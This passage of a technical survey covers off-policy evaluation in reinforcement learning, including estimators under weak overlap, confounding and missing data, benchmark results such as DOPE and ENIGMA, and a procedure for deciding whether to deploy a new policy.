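*Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) studies ratios that have no upper limit. One of its examples is a queue, where the state is the number of people waiting. Suppose that under the old policy at least k people are waiting with probability 0.5ᵏ. If the new policy raises this probability to 0.6ᵏ, the state ratio for a queue of k people is 0.8 × 1.2ᵏ. This ratio grows without limit as k increases, but it is square-integrable, meaning that its mean square over the log is finite (here, 1.14). If the new policy instead raises the probability to 0.8ᵏ, the ratio is 0.4 × 1.6ᵏ, which is about 4,800 for a queue of 20, and its mean square is infinite.

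Their truncated doubly robust estimator changes one part of the doubly robust formula. It caps the estimated state ratio û at a level τₜ that rises with the step t:

(1 − γ) · E[q̂(s₀,π)] + (1/T) · Σₜ min(û(sₜ), τₜ) · [π(aₜ|sₜ)/b(aₜ|sₜ)] · (rₜ + γq̂(sₜ₊₁,π) − q̂(sₜ,aₜ))

The cap limits how much a few enormous weights can distort the estimate. It reduces accuracy only slightly if the Q-function is good, because the weights multiply just the Bellman errors, which then average close to zero.

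The rate at which the error shrinks depends on how common large ratios are. Let δ be a number such that the chance of a state ratio above y falls at least as fast as y^(−(1+δ)). For one long run of T steps, the mean squared error shrinks as follows, provided that the product of the squared errors in the ratio and the Q-function shrinks at least as fast:

| Tail of the state ratio | Cap at step t | Mean squared error |
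|---|---|---|
| δ above 1 (square-integrable) | √t or higher | 1/T |
| δ equal to 1 | √t | log(T)/T |
| δ between 0 and 1 | t^(1/(1+δ)) | T^(−2δ/(1+δ)) |

In the first case, Mehrabi and Wager also prove, under slightly stronger conditions, that the estimate is approximately normal and attains the lowest possible variance, as it does with bounded ratios. For the queue with probabilities 0.8ᵏ, δ ≈ 0.47, so halving the estimate's typical error takes nearly nine times as much data, instead of the usual four.

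An analyst can't easily measure δ, since it depends on the rarest states. For average rewards, Mehrabi and Wager show that the state ratio is square-integrable if the product of two other quantities is below 1: the largest action ratio, and the factor by which a single step shrinks the difference between any two state distributions. This condition is demanding. With action ratios of up to 2, each step must more than halve the difference. If each step instead shrinks it by only a tenth, the guaranteed rate is so slow that halving the error takes about 190 times as much data. Hu and Wager showed earlier that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate for all such processes, though a particular process may still be much easier. The machine fails the condition, because its product is 5 × 0.48 = 2.4, yet its ratio never exceeds 4.4375.

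The capped estimator had a smaller mean squared error than the ordinary doubly robust estimator in two simulations. One used a chain of 20 states in which the ratio is bounded but reaches about 19 trillion in the last state. The other used a queue with an average of 0.18 arrivals per step under the old policy and 0.9 under the new one. However, Mehrabi and Wager gave both estimators the exact ratio, whereas an analyst has to estimate it in the states with the fewest records. Their theory also requires known action probabilities and bounded action ratios, so it does not cover a target policy that takes actions the old one never took.

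### Bounds from smoothness

Without coverage, an analyst can report a range of values instead of a single estimate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do this for single decisions by splitting the new policy's value into a covered part, which they estimate by ordinary reweighting, and an uncovered part, which they bound.

Suppose a hospital gave a drug only to patients with a risk score below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 70% of them recovered, regardless of score. A new policy would also treat the patients above 0.5, whose scores are evenly spread. Without further assumptions, their recovery rate on the drug could be anything from 0% to 100%.

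Khan and colleagues assume that the expected outcome is Lipschitz, meaning that it differs by at most L times the distance between two patients. Each covered patient j then limits the outcome of an uncovered patient i:

μ̂(xⱼ) − L · d(xᵢ,xⱼ) ≤ outcome for i ≤ μ̂(xⱼ) + L · d(xᵢ,xⱼ)

where μ̂ is the outcome model fitted to the covered patients and d is the distance. The analyst takes the tightest limits for each uncovered patient and averages them. With L = 1, the recovery rate of the untreated group must lie between 0.45 and 0.91. If the hospital also assumes that recovery never improves as risk rises, the upper end falls to 0.70.

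The bounds have a simple formula because uncovered patients place no useful limits on each other. By the triangle inequality, a limit that passes through another uncovered patient is never tighter than the direct limit from a covered patient. The analyst has to choose L, however, and the estimated bounds converge slowly. With d measurements per patient, their squared error shrinks as n^(−2/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. With eight measurements, halving the typical error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

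Khan and colleagues tested the method on a yeast classification dataset with eight measurements, which they turned into a decision problem. The old policy was the target policy with all action probabilities below 5% set to zero. With L = 5, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 71% of samples of 1,000 records and 98% of samples of 10,000. With L = 1, the fitted model usually broke the smoothness limit in samples of 2,000 or more, so the method gave no interval. Data can therefore rule out an L that is too small, but only within the covered region. L = 5 is a weak assumption because it allows two records that differ by 0.2 in one measurement to differ by 1 in expected outcome, the entire possible range.

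In a sequence of decisions, an untried action also affects later states, so the analyst would have to bound its Q-value instead of its immediate reward. Jiang and Huang's minimax interval does this using an assumed class of Q-functions.

### Counting reward only up to the first uncovered step

Coverage-stopped FORE, by van der Laan and Kallus, estimates only the reward that the new policy would earn before its first uncovered step. In each round, a classifier compares the logged state-action pairs with the pairs the new policy would reach next. The algorithm discards any probability that flows into uncovered pairs and caps very large ratios. It does not rescale the ratios to average 1, so their average m estimates the discounted share of time before the first uncovered step.

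If no reward is negative, the stopped value is a lower bound on ρ(π), because stopping can only discard gains. If some rewards are negative, the stopped value can exceed ρ(π). Suppose the machine's log includes fast running, but the recorder switches off during a Fault. The new policy spends 52.6% of its discounted time in Normal before the first breakdown and earns 1.5 per step there, so its stopped value is 0.789, higher than the old policy's value of 0.748. An analyst who treated 0.789 as a lower bound would recommend the new policy, whose true value is −0.117.

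For rewards between r_min and r_max, van der Laan and Kallus give bounds that hold in either case:

stopped value + r_min · (1 − m) ≤ ρ(π) ≤ stopped value + r_max · (1 − m)

With rewards between −10 and 2, the range for the machine is −3.95 to 1.74. It contains the true value but is too wide to support a conclusion. The −10 has to come from outside the log, because the log contains no Fault steps. In the log with no fast steps, m is only 0.09, and the range widens to −9.0 to 1.91.

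Van der Laan and Kallus tested the method on problems where coverage ranged from none of the contexts to all of them. With 10,000 records and some coverage missing, the method's median error in estimating the stopped value was 0.0067, compared with 0.315 for standard FORE and 0.124 for standard FORE with its ratios capped at 20 afterwards. These results show that capping is a poor substitute for removing uncovered flow, but since all three errors are relative to the stopped value, they don't show that the stopped value is closer to ρ(π). The method also needs a classifier that can represent the right boundary in every round, a requirement that resembles completeness.

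### Hidden causes of the logged actions

A log that covers every recorded state and action can still mislead. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be cool or hot at each step, and the log does not record which. Running fast never causes a breakdown when the machine is cool, but causes one 40% of the time when it is hot. The operators could feel the heat, so they ran the machine fast in 18% of cool steps and only 2% of hot ones.

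The old policy still ran fast 10% of the time overall, but only 4% of its fast steps ended in a breakdown. The new policy's choices don't depend on temperature, so 20% of its fast steps would end in one. Even with unlimited data, every method that treats the log as complete estimates the new policy's value at 1.136, above the old policy's 1.028, when its true value is −0.117. Temperature is an unobserved confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the choice of action and its result.

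*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) points out that no method can identify a policy's value if confounding is unrestricted, and that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Analysts usually respond with a sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a limit on the confounding and calculate the range of values that limit allows.

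Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, do this with stationary density ratios. Their limit Γ is the largest factor by which the hidden variable can raise or lower the odds of an action, relative to the odds in the log. Since the true action probabilities are uncertain, many state ratios can satisfy the balance equation. Kallus and Zhou look for the ones that give the lowest and highest average reward. Applying the same limit to the machine's discounted value gives these ranges:

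| Assumed limit Γ | Range for the new policy's value |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 1.14 |
| 1.34 | 1.03 to 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.83 to 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.53 to 1.35 |
| 5.44 | −0.12 to 1.40 |

At Γ = 1.34, the lower end of the range falls to the old policy's value, so fairly weak confounding could overturn the recommendation. The actual confounding corresponds to Γ = 5.44, but we cannot determine this from the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* treats a narrow range as a sign that the estimate is trustworthy, which is true only if the chosen Γ is large enough.

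Kallus and Zhou also assume that past actions do not influence the hidden variable. A patient's income or a fresh random shock at each step would qualify, but heat that builds up after fast running would not. Checking a single candidate ratio is a linear program, but finding the extreme values is a nonconvex problem. Their practical algorithm takes gradient steps and may stop short of the extremes, which would make the range too narrow.

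Without a stationary ratio, the bounds can be much wider. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds that allow confounding at every decision widen exponentially with the horizon and are uninformative beyond a handful of periods. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, develops worst-case bounds for finite horizons, assuming the hidden variables are drawn independently in each period.

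### States that are only partly recorded

A missing variable can cause problems even if it did not influence the logged actions. If unrecorded heat persists in the machine for several steps, the recorded state no longer determines the chance of a breakdown, and the Markov assumption fails. Trajectory weights remain correct if the analyst knows the action probabilities and they depended only on recorded information. Mehrabi and Wager describe an estimator by Hu and Wager that restarts the product of action ratios whenever the process returns to a known reset state. For the machine, a reset might be a full service that cools and restores it. Such resets must be frequent to avoid the curse of horizon.

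If the hidden variable did influence the actions, an analyst can sometimes use proxies, which are recorded variables related to the hidden one. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use them to recover the expected reward of a policy that depends only on the recorded state. Their method relies on invertibility conditions, which roughly require that different mixtures of the hidden variable's values produce different patterns in the proxies. For example, vibration readings could stand in for temperature only if hot and cool machines vibrate differently. The analyst can't check this directly without measuring the temperature.

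### Missing records

Many logged runs end early because patients leave hospital or users stop rating films. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the remaining records are enough to estimate a policy's long-run reward if the recorded history fully explains who drops out, but the estimate can be biased if dropout depends on the unrecorded outcome.

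For example, if half of the machine's breakdown records are missing, the breakdown rate after fast steps appears to be 11% instead of 20%, and the estimated value of the new policy is 0.542 instead of −0.117. Counting each surviving breakdown record twice restores the correct rate. Wang and colleagues generalise this by weighting each surviving record by the inverse of its probability of surviving.

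That probability is hard to estimate when it depends on missing information. Wang and colleagues use a "shadow variable", which is related to the outcome but has no further connection to dropout once the outcome is known. Deciding whether a variable qualifies, or whether dropout depends on the missing outcome at all, requires subject knowledge.

In a simulation with 1,000 runs of ten steps, ignoring dropout gave a bias of −0.61, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 82% of the time. With 500 runs they contained it 90% of the time, so more data made the intervals less reliable. Weighting reduced the bias to −0.02 and raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 94%.

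They also applied the method to intensive-care records of sepsis, in which about 72% of patients had incomplete records over the period studied. Weighting barely changed the estimates. For a treatment policy trained with BCQ, an offline learning method, the estimate rose from 5.00 to 5.12. To test the correction, they deleted parts of 4,490 complete patient records according to a known rule. The complete records gave the BCQ policy a value of 2.09. After the deletions, the unweighted estimate was 1.40 and the weighted one 2.15, but the standard error grew from 0.47 to 0.80. These estimates came from a Q-function, although Wang and colleagues also outline a version for density ratios.

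### An environment that changes after logging

A log reflects the transition probabilities at the time of recording. If worn parts later raise the machine's breakdown rate from 20% to 30%, the new policy's value falls from −0.117 to −0.766, but the old log contains no evidence of the change.

An analyst who can specify the change can account for it in the balance equation by multiplying each transition's contribution by its new probability divided by its old one. Breakdowns after fast steps then count 1.5 times, and fast steps without a breakdown count 0.875 times. Repeating the calculation for several plausible breakdown rates gives a range of values. These rates have to come from engineers, recent measurements or some other source outside the log. The method can't handle transitions that never occurred during logging.

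*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers this problem for single decisions when a hidden variable affects both action and reward in the logged data. The policy will run in a different setting from the one where the data were logged, and it uses only the recorded context.

### What an analyst can check

Three checks need only the log, the start distribution and the target policy: whether the ratios average about 1, how large the effective sample size is, and whether the ratios satisfy the balance equation on held-out records for test functions not used in the fitting. The table applies these checks to the machine, assuming unlimited data. Each test function equals 1 for one state-action pair and 0 elsewhere, and the last column gives the largest difference between the flow into a pair and its weighted share of the log.

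| Situation | Estimate | True value | Average ratio | Effective sample size, % of records | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio | −0.117 | −0.117 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Only the actions corrected | 1.136 | −0.117 | 1 | 37 | 0.07 |
| No fast steps in the log, ratio forced to average 1 | 1 | −0.117 | 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Hidden temperature | 1.136 | −0.117 | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Breakdown rate rises after logging | −0.117 | −0.766 | 1 | 36 | 0 |

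The average ratio is 1 in every row. Many estimators fix this average at 1 or penalise departures from 1, but it is a useful warning only if the method leaves it free to vary. In the third row, for example, an analyst who used the known action probabilities without rescaling would get an average of 0.09.

The effective sample size is highest in the row with no coverage, because the weights there are equal and equal weights maximize it. It can also mislead when coverage is thin. If the old policy runs fast in 0.1% of Normal steps, about 37% of logs of 1,000 steps contain no fast step. All the weights in such a log are equal, so the effective sample size appears to be 1,000 when the correct figure is about 4. The true ratios in that log would average 0.43, which would reveal the problem, but the average of estimated ratios may not reveal it.

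With these test functions, the balance check detects both the uncorrected states and the missing fast steps. A test function that depends only on the state would not detect the missing fast steps, because that log contains only one state.

None of the three checks detects the hidden temperature or the later change in the breakdown rate. In both cases, the ratio is exactly right for the process recorded in the log, but the new policy would operate under a different process.

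## How accurate the estimates are in tests

Most tests of estimators use simulators, where researchers can measure the target policy's true value. These tests also include problems too complicated for the theory to cover.

### Measures of accuracy

A test usually includes several target policies. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) ran each policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value. They report the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the true value. Many papers instead report the mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors.

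Rank correlation compares the order of the policies by estimated value with their order by true value. It is 1 if the orders agree, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Regret@k measures what an analyst loses by shortlisting the k policies with the highest estimates:

regret@k = true value of the best policy overall − true value of the best policy on the shortlist

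Suppose there are three candidate policies for the machine, which run it fast in 20%, 30% and 50% of Normal steps. Two invented estimators give these results:

| | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in 20% of Normal steps | 0.512 | 1.512 | 0.35 |
| Fast in 30% | 0.290 | 1.290 | 0.40 |
| Fast in 50% | −0.117 | 0.883 | −0.10 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.5 |
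| Regret@1 | | 0 | 0.222 |
| Regret@2 | | 0 | 0 |

Estimator A ranks the three candidate policies correctly, although each of its estimates is too high by 1. Estimator B is about ten times as accurate but picks the wrong policy as the best. An analyst who only wants to know which candidate to try first would do better with A. But A rates all three above the old policy, whose value is 0.748, when all three are worse.

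### A comparison of 33 methods

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments with discrete actions, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. The only density-ratio method tested was Liu and colleagues' state-ratio estimator, because the DICE estimators were too new to include.

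No method was best in every experiment. Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each method's error was within 10% of the lowest error in an experiment. MAGIC, which combines a fitted Q-function with trajectory weights and chooses how far along each trajectory to rely on the weights, had the highest rate, at 30%. The rate was 24% for fitted Q-evaluation, 19% for the state-ratio method and 5% for the best form of importance sampling.

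The state-ratio method was much more accurate than importance sampling on very long runs, as the theory predicts. It also did well in problems small enough to store a value for every state. When the states were images, it was hard to choose a good kernel, and the method sometimes did worse than other methods. In Enduro, with runs of 1,000 steps, none of the methods that fit a Q-function, a model or a ratio convincingly beat the plain average of the logged rewards.

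In another experiment, Voloshin and colleagues started with short runs and similar policies, then raised the worst-case trajectory weight by the same amount in two ways. Longer runs made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, and a larger difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. A method that removes the curse of horizon therefore still leaves an important source of error, the difference between the policies. They published the final version of the study in 2021, along with their test software, the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite.

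### The Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark

Fu and colleagues' DOPE benchmark has harder tasks with continuous actions, such as making simulated robots walk or handle objects. Each task has between 10 and 96 target policies, and the estimators do not get the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

The RL Unplugged tasks have favourable data. Their logs record agents throughout training, so they include both good and bad behaviour. The target policies are learned offline from the same logs, which keeps them fairly close to the data. The D4RL logs come from sources such as random play, human demonstrations and partly trained agents, but most of the target policies are trained separately, so these policies may behave quite differently from anything in the logs.

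The table gives each method's median result over the tasks. Errors are in units of reward, so they can't be compared between the two groups. Regret is scaled so that 1 is the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Method | RL Unplugged: error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 | D4RL: error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
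| Learned model, feed-forward | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | – | – | – |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, squared error | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust, with trajectory weights | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| BestDICE | 31.4 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
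| Variational power method | 46.2 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |

BestDICE and the variational power method both estimate density ratios, and neither ranked the policies better than chance. The distributional version of fitted Q-evaluation ranked them better than BestDICE did on all nine RL Unplugged tasks.

BestDICE did better on absolute error. On a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, its error was 23, compared with 37 and 48 for the two versions of fitted Q-evaluation. But its rank correlation on that task was 0.07, while theirs were 0.67 and 0.56. In its worst result, on one of the D4RL logs of a four-legged robot in a maze, BestDICE's absolute error was 19.6, while no other method's exceeded 1.6.

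Bad code probably doesn't explain these results. Ofir Nachum and Mengjiao Yang, who had developed DICE estimators, helped create the benchmark, and the tests used the code from Yang and colleagues' paper. Missing data probably doesn't explain the RL Unplugged results either, since those logs were chosen for their broad coverage.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the policies relate to the log. In their experience, every method works better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy. The Cartpole and Reacher tests in the DualDICE paper used such a behaviour policy, but the DOPE tasks do not. They also note that Q-functions and learned models may benefit from years of engineering on similar control tasks.

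Deterministic target policies may have added to the difficulty. When actions are continuous, a log almost never contains the exact action such a policy would take, so an estimator can return a density ratio only by treating nearby actions as equivalent. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used more varied candidate policies with added noise, and found step-wise importance sampling and doubly robust estimates more accurate than they were in DOPE. The paper also notes that online services can easily record their action probabilities, which removes another source of error.

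### Later results on the same tasks

The DOPE results are several years old, and later papers single out learned models on these tasks. The autoregressive model in the table, from *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021), predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each based on the ones before. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) still treated such models as the state of the art among model-based methods. By early 2025, energy-based transition models led on DOPE by a significant margin, according to *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025).

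*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) evaluates policies with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The model learns to generate short stretches of behaviour like those in the log, starting from any state. To evaluate a target policy π, the method adjusts each of the small steps to make the actions more likely under π and, to a lesser degree, less likely under b. Each stretch starts where the last one ended, and a second network predicts the rewards. Because the model generates several time steps at once, its errors build up more slowly than those of a model that predicts one time step at a time. Stretches of eight time steps worked best.

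The tests covered two classic control problems and three robots from the D4RL benchmark, with ten target policies for each robot. One of the competing methods was a density-ratio estimator from a 2020 paper by Mousavi and colleagues. The errors below are logarithms of the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

| | Log error: density ratio | Fitted Q-evaluation | STITCH-OPE | Rank correlation: density ratio | Fitted Q-evaluation | STITCH-OPE |
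|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −0.42 | −0.42 | −2.33 | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Walker | −0.45 | −0.48 | −1.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| HalfCheetah | −1.19 | −0.05 | −0.85 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Pendulum | −0.58 | −0.58 | −2.34 | −0.40 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 0.20 | −0.14 | −2.02 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The density-ratio estimator estimated policies' values about as accurately as fitted Q-evaluation on three tasks, much more accurately on HalfCheetah and less accurately on Acrobot. Its rankings were much less consistent. On HalfCheetah it picked a policy almost as good as the best, with a regret below 0.01, compared with 0.08 for STITCH-OPE. In DOPE, another density-ratio estimator, BestDICE, had a regret of 0.82 on the same HalfCheetah log, so a poor result for one such estimator is weak evidence against another.

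Goli and colleagues repeated the robot tests with target policies that were themselves diffusion models, and the density-ratio estimator again did well only on HalfCheetah. STITCH-OPE had the best result in 11 of 15 comparisons in the first set of tests and 6 of 9 in the second. But it needs an estimate of the behaviour policy, and the runs it generates may be physically impossible if the target policy takes actions that are not in the log.

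### DICE estimators against a newer value method

The September 2026 study by Biswas and colleagues, which compared three DICE estimators, also introduced a competing method called Mixed-AC. Mixed-AC fits a value function by testing a mixture of the one-step and two-step Bellman equations. Four of the six environments came from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In those four, the behaviour policy was a mixture of the target policy and a more random one, which should have suited the DICE estimators.

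The table shows the mean squared error over 100 logs. The errors are for the total discounted reward, without the factor 1 − γ, and cannot be compared between environments because the reward scales differ.

| Environment | Mixed-AC | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated process | 0.047 | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 |
| Partly observed process | 0.0009 | 0.126 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 |
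| Opening a door | 0.115 | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Pressing a button | 0.0035 | 0.0122 | 0.0086 | 0.0153 |
| Turning a tap | 0.159 | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 |

Mixed-AC was the most accurate in five of the six environments, although its lead over GenDICE on the door and drawer tasks was small enough to be due to chance. BestDICE was by far the most accurate in the simple process. Fitted Q-evaluation was tested only in a separate comparison of values at individual states, so the study does not show how it compares with the DICE estimators.

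The MetaWorld tests also show how much self-normalising the weights can matter, meaning dividing each weight by the average weight. These weights are not density ratios. Mixed-AC uses the action-probability ratio π/b for one step, and the product of two such ratios for two steps. In a test with about 2,000 transitions per log, the error in the values of individual states changed as follows:

| Task | Mean squared error, raw weights | Mean squared error, self-normalised weights |
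|---|---|---|
| Door | 204 | 0.236 |
| Drawer | 82 | 0.120 |
| Button | 5.8 | 0.0036 |
| Tap | 281 | 0.121 |

Self-normalising the weights reduced the error by a factor of roughly 700 to 2,300. A likely reason is that the weights multiply the value of the next state during fitting. If the one-step weights average c instead of 1, the method effectively uses a discount of cγ. At γ = 0.9, this discount exceeds 1 when c is above 1.11, and the fitted values can then become enormous.

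An average that is too high causes less error in a density-ratio estimate, because it only multiplies the final result by c. The DICE estimates in the comparison were already self-normalised, so these figures are not evidence that DICE estimators could improve by a similar factor.

Self-normalising also left the weights unequal. On the door task, the two-step weights had an effective sample size of about 151, and the largest 1% made up about 24% of the total.

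### Choosing settings without the true value

Most estimators have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the size of a network, its learning rate or the strength of a penalty.

Researchers often choose these settings by measuring the error against the true value, which a real user doesn't have, as in the GradientDICE and AVG-DICE papers. Biswas and colleagues chose the settings for Mixed-AC by its true error in five pilot runs but list a single fixed configuration for GenDICE and BestDICE, which may have favoured Mixed-AC. Fu and colleagues tested the variational power method more realistically. They used the true values to tune it on one Cartpole task, then kept the same settings for all the other tasks.

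*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* leaves fitted Q-evaluation and DICE largely untuned, because tuning from logged data alone is itself difficult. This is closer to a real user's situation, but it may understate how well the methods can perform.

Biswas and colleagues tested two rules that use only the log to choose the share of the two-step equation in the mixture. There were five candidate shares, including zero. The first rule fits a value function with each share and picks the share whose function least violates its own mixed equation on held-out records. It found the best share in 39% to 65% of runs, depending on the environment, compared with 20% for a random choice. On the tap task, however, the mean squared error was 0.222 with the chosen shares, compared with 0.116 with the best ones.

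The second rule tests every candidate against the same one-step and two-step equations and allows for sampling noise. It found the best share in only 3% to 39% of runs, although this approach seems fairer. In all six environments, it gave a higher average error than always setting the share to zero. In the simple process, the error was 0.82 with the rule and 0.15 without it. A value function can satisfy the tested equations well and still be inaccurate.

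Voloshin and colleagues advise choosing the simpler method when several are available, which leaves fewer settings to get wrong. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a way to choose among candidate policies without tuning any settings.

### Dialogue systems and human ratings

Comparisons with real people avoid the simplifications of a simulator. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, used a DICE estimator to predict how people would rate dialogue systems, and compared the predictions with actual ratings. Kong and colleagues checked offline scores against live tests at Netflix, but those scores concern single decisions with known probabilities, so they provide little evidence about density ratios.

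In ENIGMA, the method of Jiang and colleagues, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the system's next reply. The person's response determines the next state, and the only reward is a rating at the end. DICE estimators are designed for a process that never ends, but conversations end after different numbers of steps. Jiang and colleagues therefore add dummy steps until every conversation has the same length, T_max, and then start a new one. The long-run average reward is then the expected rating divided by T_max.

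Because the state is the whole conversation history, the exact density ratio varies at least as much as a trajectory weight. Any advantage over trajectory weights therefore has to come from treating similar conversations alike. ENIGMA does this by building both of its functions on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Without that pretraining, the estimates were less stable and less accurate.

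In the first test, 20 people each had five conversations with each of 24 flight-booking systems, giving 100 rated conversations per system. ENIGMA predicted each system's score from the conversations of the other 23. The second test used 29 systems for casual chat, which people had rated on ten qualities such as fluency and interest. The main alternative to ENIGMA was self-play, in which a second program takes the place of the person.

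| Test | Correlation with human ratings: ENIGMA | Self-play | Rank correlation: ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking, all systems | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Flight booking, better systems only | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Casual chat, all data | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Casual chat, half the data | 0.91 | – | 0.78 | – |
| Casual chat, a tenth of the data | 0.73 | – | 0.52 | – |
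| Casual chat, no data from similar systems | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

These rankings are much better than BestDICE's in DOPE, even though ENIGMA uses a similar estimator. ENIGMA also outperformed BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference replies. BLEU scores had almost no correlation with success at booking flights. Language models have become much better at imitating people since 2021, so ENIGMA's lead over self-play might be smaller today.

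The correlations are strong evidence that ENIGMA can rank systems but weaker evidence that its estimated ratings are accurate, because adding the same amount to every estimate would leave the correlations unchanged. For two of the booking systems, Jiang and colleagues also plotted the estimates during training. These approached the true ratings only when the weights were self-normalised. A Q-function fitted to the same data stayed at zero, probably because the only reward comes at the end of a conversation.

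The logs were also unusually suitable because they recorded conversations with systems similar to the one under evaluation. Jiang and colleagues chose these over conversations between two people, since human agents almost always book the right flight and their logs would contain few of the failures a program produces. When they removed the most similar systems from the chat data, the rank correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.52, the same as with only a tenth of the data.

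## Using the estimate in a deployment decision

Even when candidate policies are ranked correctly, the best of them may be worse than the policy already in use. A deployment decision therefore requires comparing the candidate with that policy and allowing for the chance that the comparison is wrong.

### The argument for evaluating first

The case for scoring a policy on old records before running it rests on five premises:

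1. Running a bad policy can do serious harm.
2. The old records contain enough evidence about what the new policy would do.
3. An analyst can turn that evidence into a bound that is seldom wrong.
4. The recorded rewards and costs measure what the decision maker cares about.
5. Waiting does less harm than deploying a bad policy.

If all five hold, it makes sense to keep the old policy until the bound favours the new one. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return before anyone runs it, because a bad policy can be costly or dangerous to execute. Possible harm is a strong reason for caution when treating septic shock, but a weak one when choosing film artwork, where a live test does little damage.

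The harm from waiting is easy to overlook because holding back looks safe. If the vasopressin rule is better than current practice, patients receive worse care than they could each month that hospitals delay. When delay would do a lot of harm, the decision maker can reasonably accept a higher risk of error.

### A decision procedure

The premises suggest the following steps:

1. Name the incumbent, which is the policy that would stay in place otherwise.
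2. Write down the reward, and list the harms separately, each with its own cost function and limit.
3. Check coverage. If the new policy would do things the log lacks, change the policy or go to step 6.
4. Choose a candidate on one part of the log and compute its bounds on another part.
5. Adopt the candidate if the lower bound on its reward is above the incumbent's value and the upper bound on every cost is below its limit.
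6. Otherwise keep the incumbent or run a limited trial.

Suppose the machine's owner will accept at most 5% of discounted time in Fault. The incumbent runs the machine fast in 10% of Normal steps. The table shows the procedure applied to two candidates, using 1,000 independent test records, the true ratios, and one-sided 95% bounds. It assumes that the estimates happen to equal the true values.

| Candidate | Gain over incumbent | Lower bound on gain | Time in Fault | Upper bound on time in Fault | Decision |
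|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in 5% of Normal steps | 0.124 | 0.076 | 1.6% | 2.1% | Adopt |
| Fast in 50% of Normal steps | −0.865 | −1.20 | 14.1% | 18.1% | Keep the incumbent |

The gain is easier to estimate than the two values separately. Multiplying each logged reward by w − 1 estimates the gain directly, so much of the chance variation cancels. For the cautious candidate, the standard error of the gain is 0.029, compared with 0.071 if the two values were estimated from separate logs of this size.

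*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a bound on the gain in this way, and keeps the incumbent's choice wherever its learned policy abstains. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to a driving system, but compares the candidate's lower bound with a single estimate of the current policy's performance, which leaves out the uncertainty in that estimate.

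When coverage is thin in only a few places, an analyst may be able to repair the policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes an algorithm that keeps the old policy's probability for any state-action pair with fewer than a set number of records and tries to improve the policy elsewhere.

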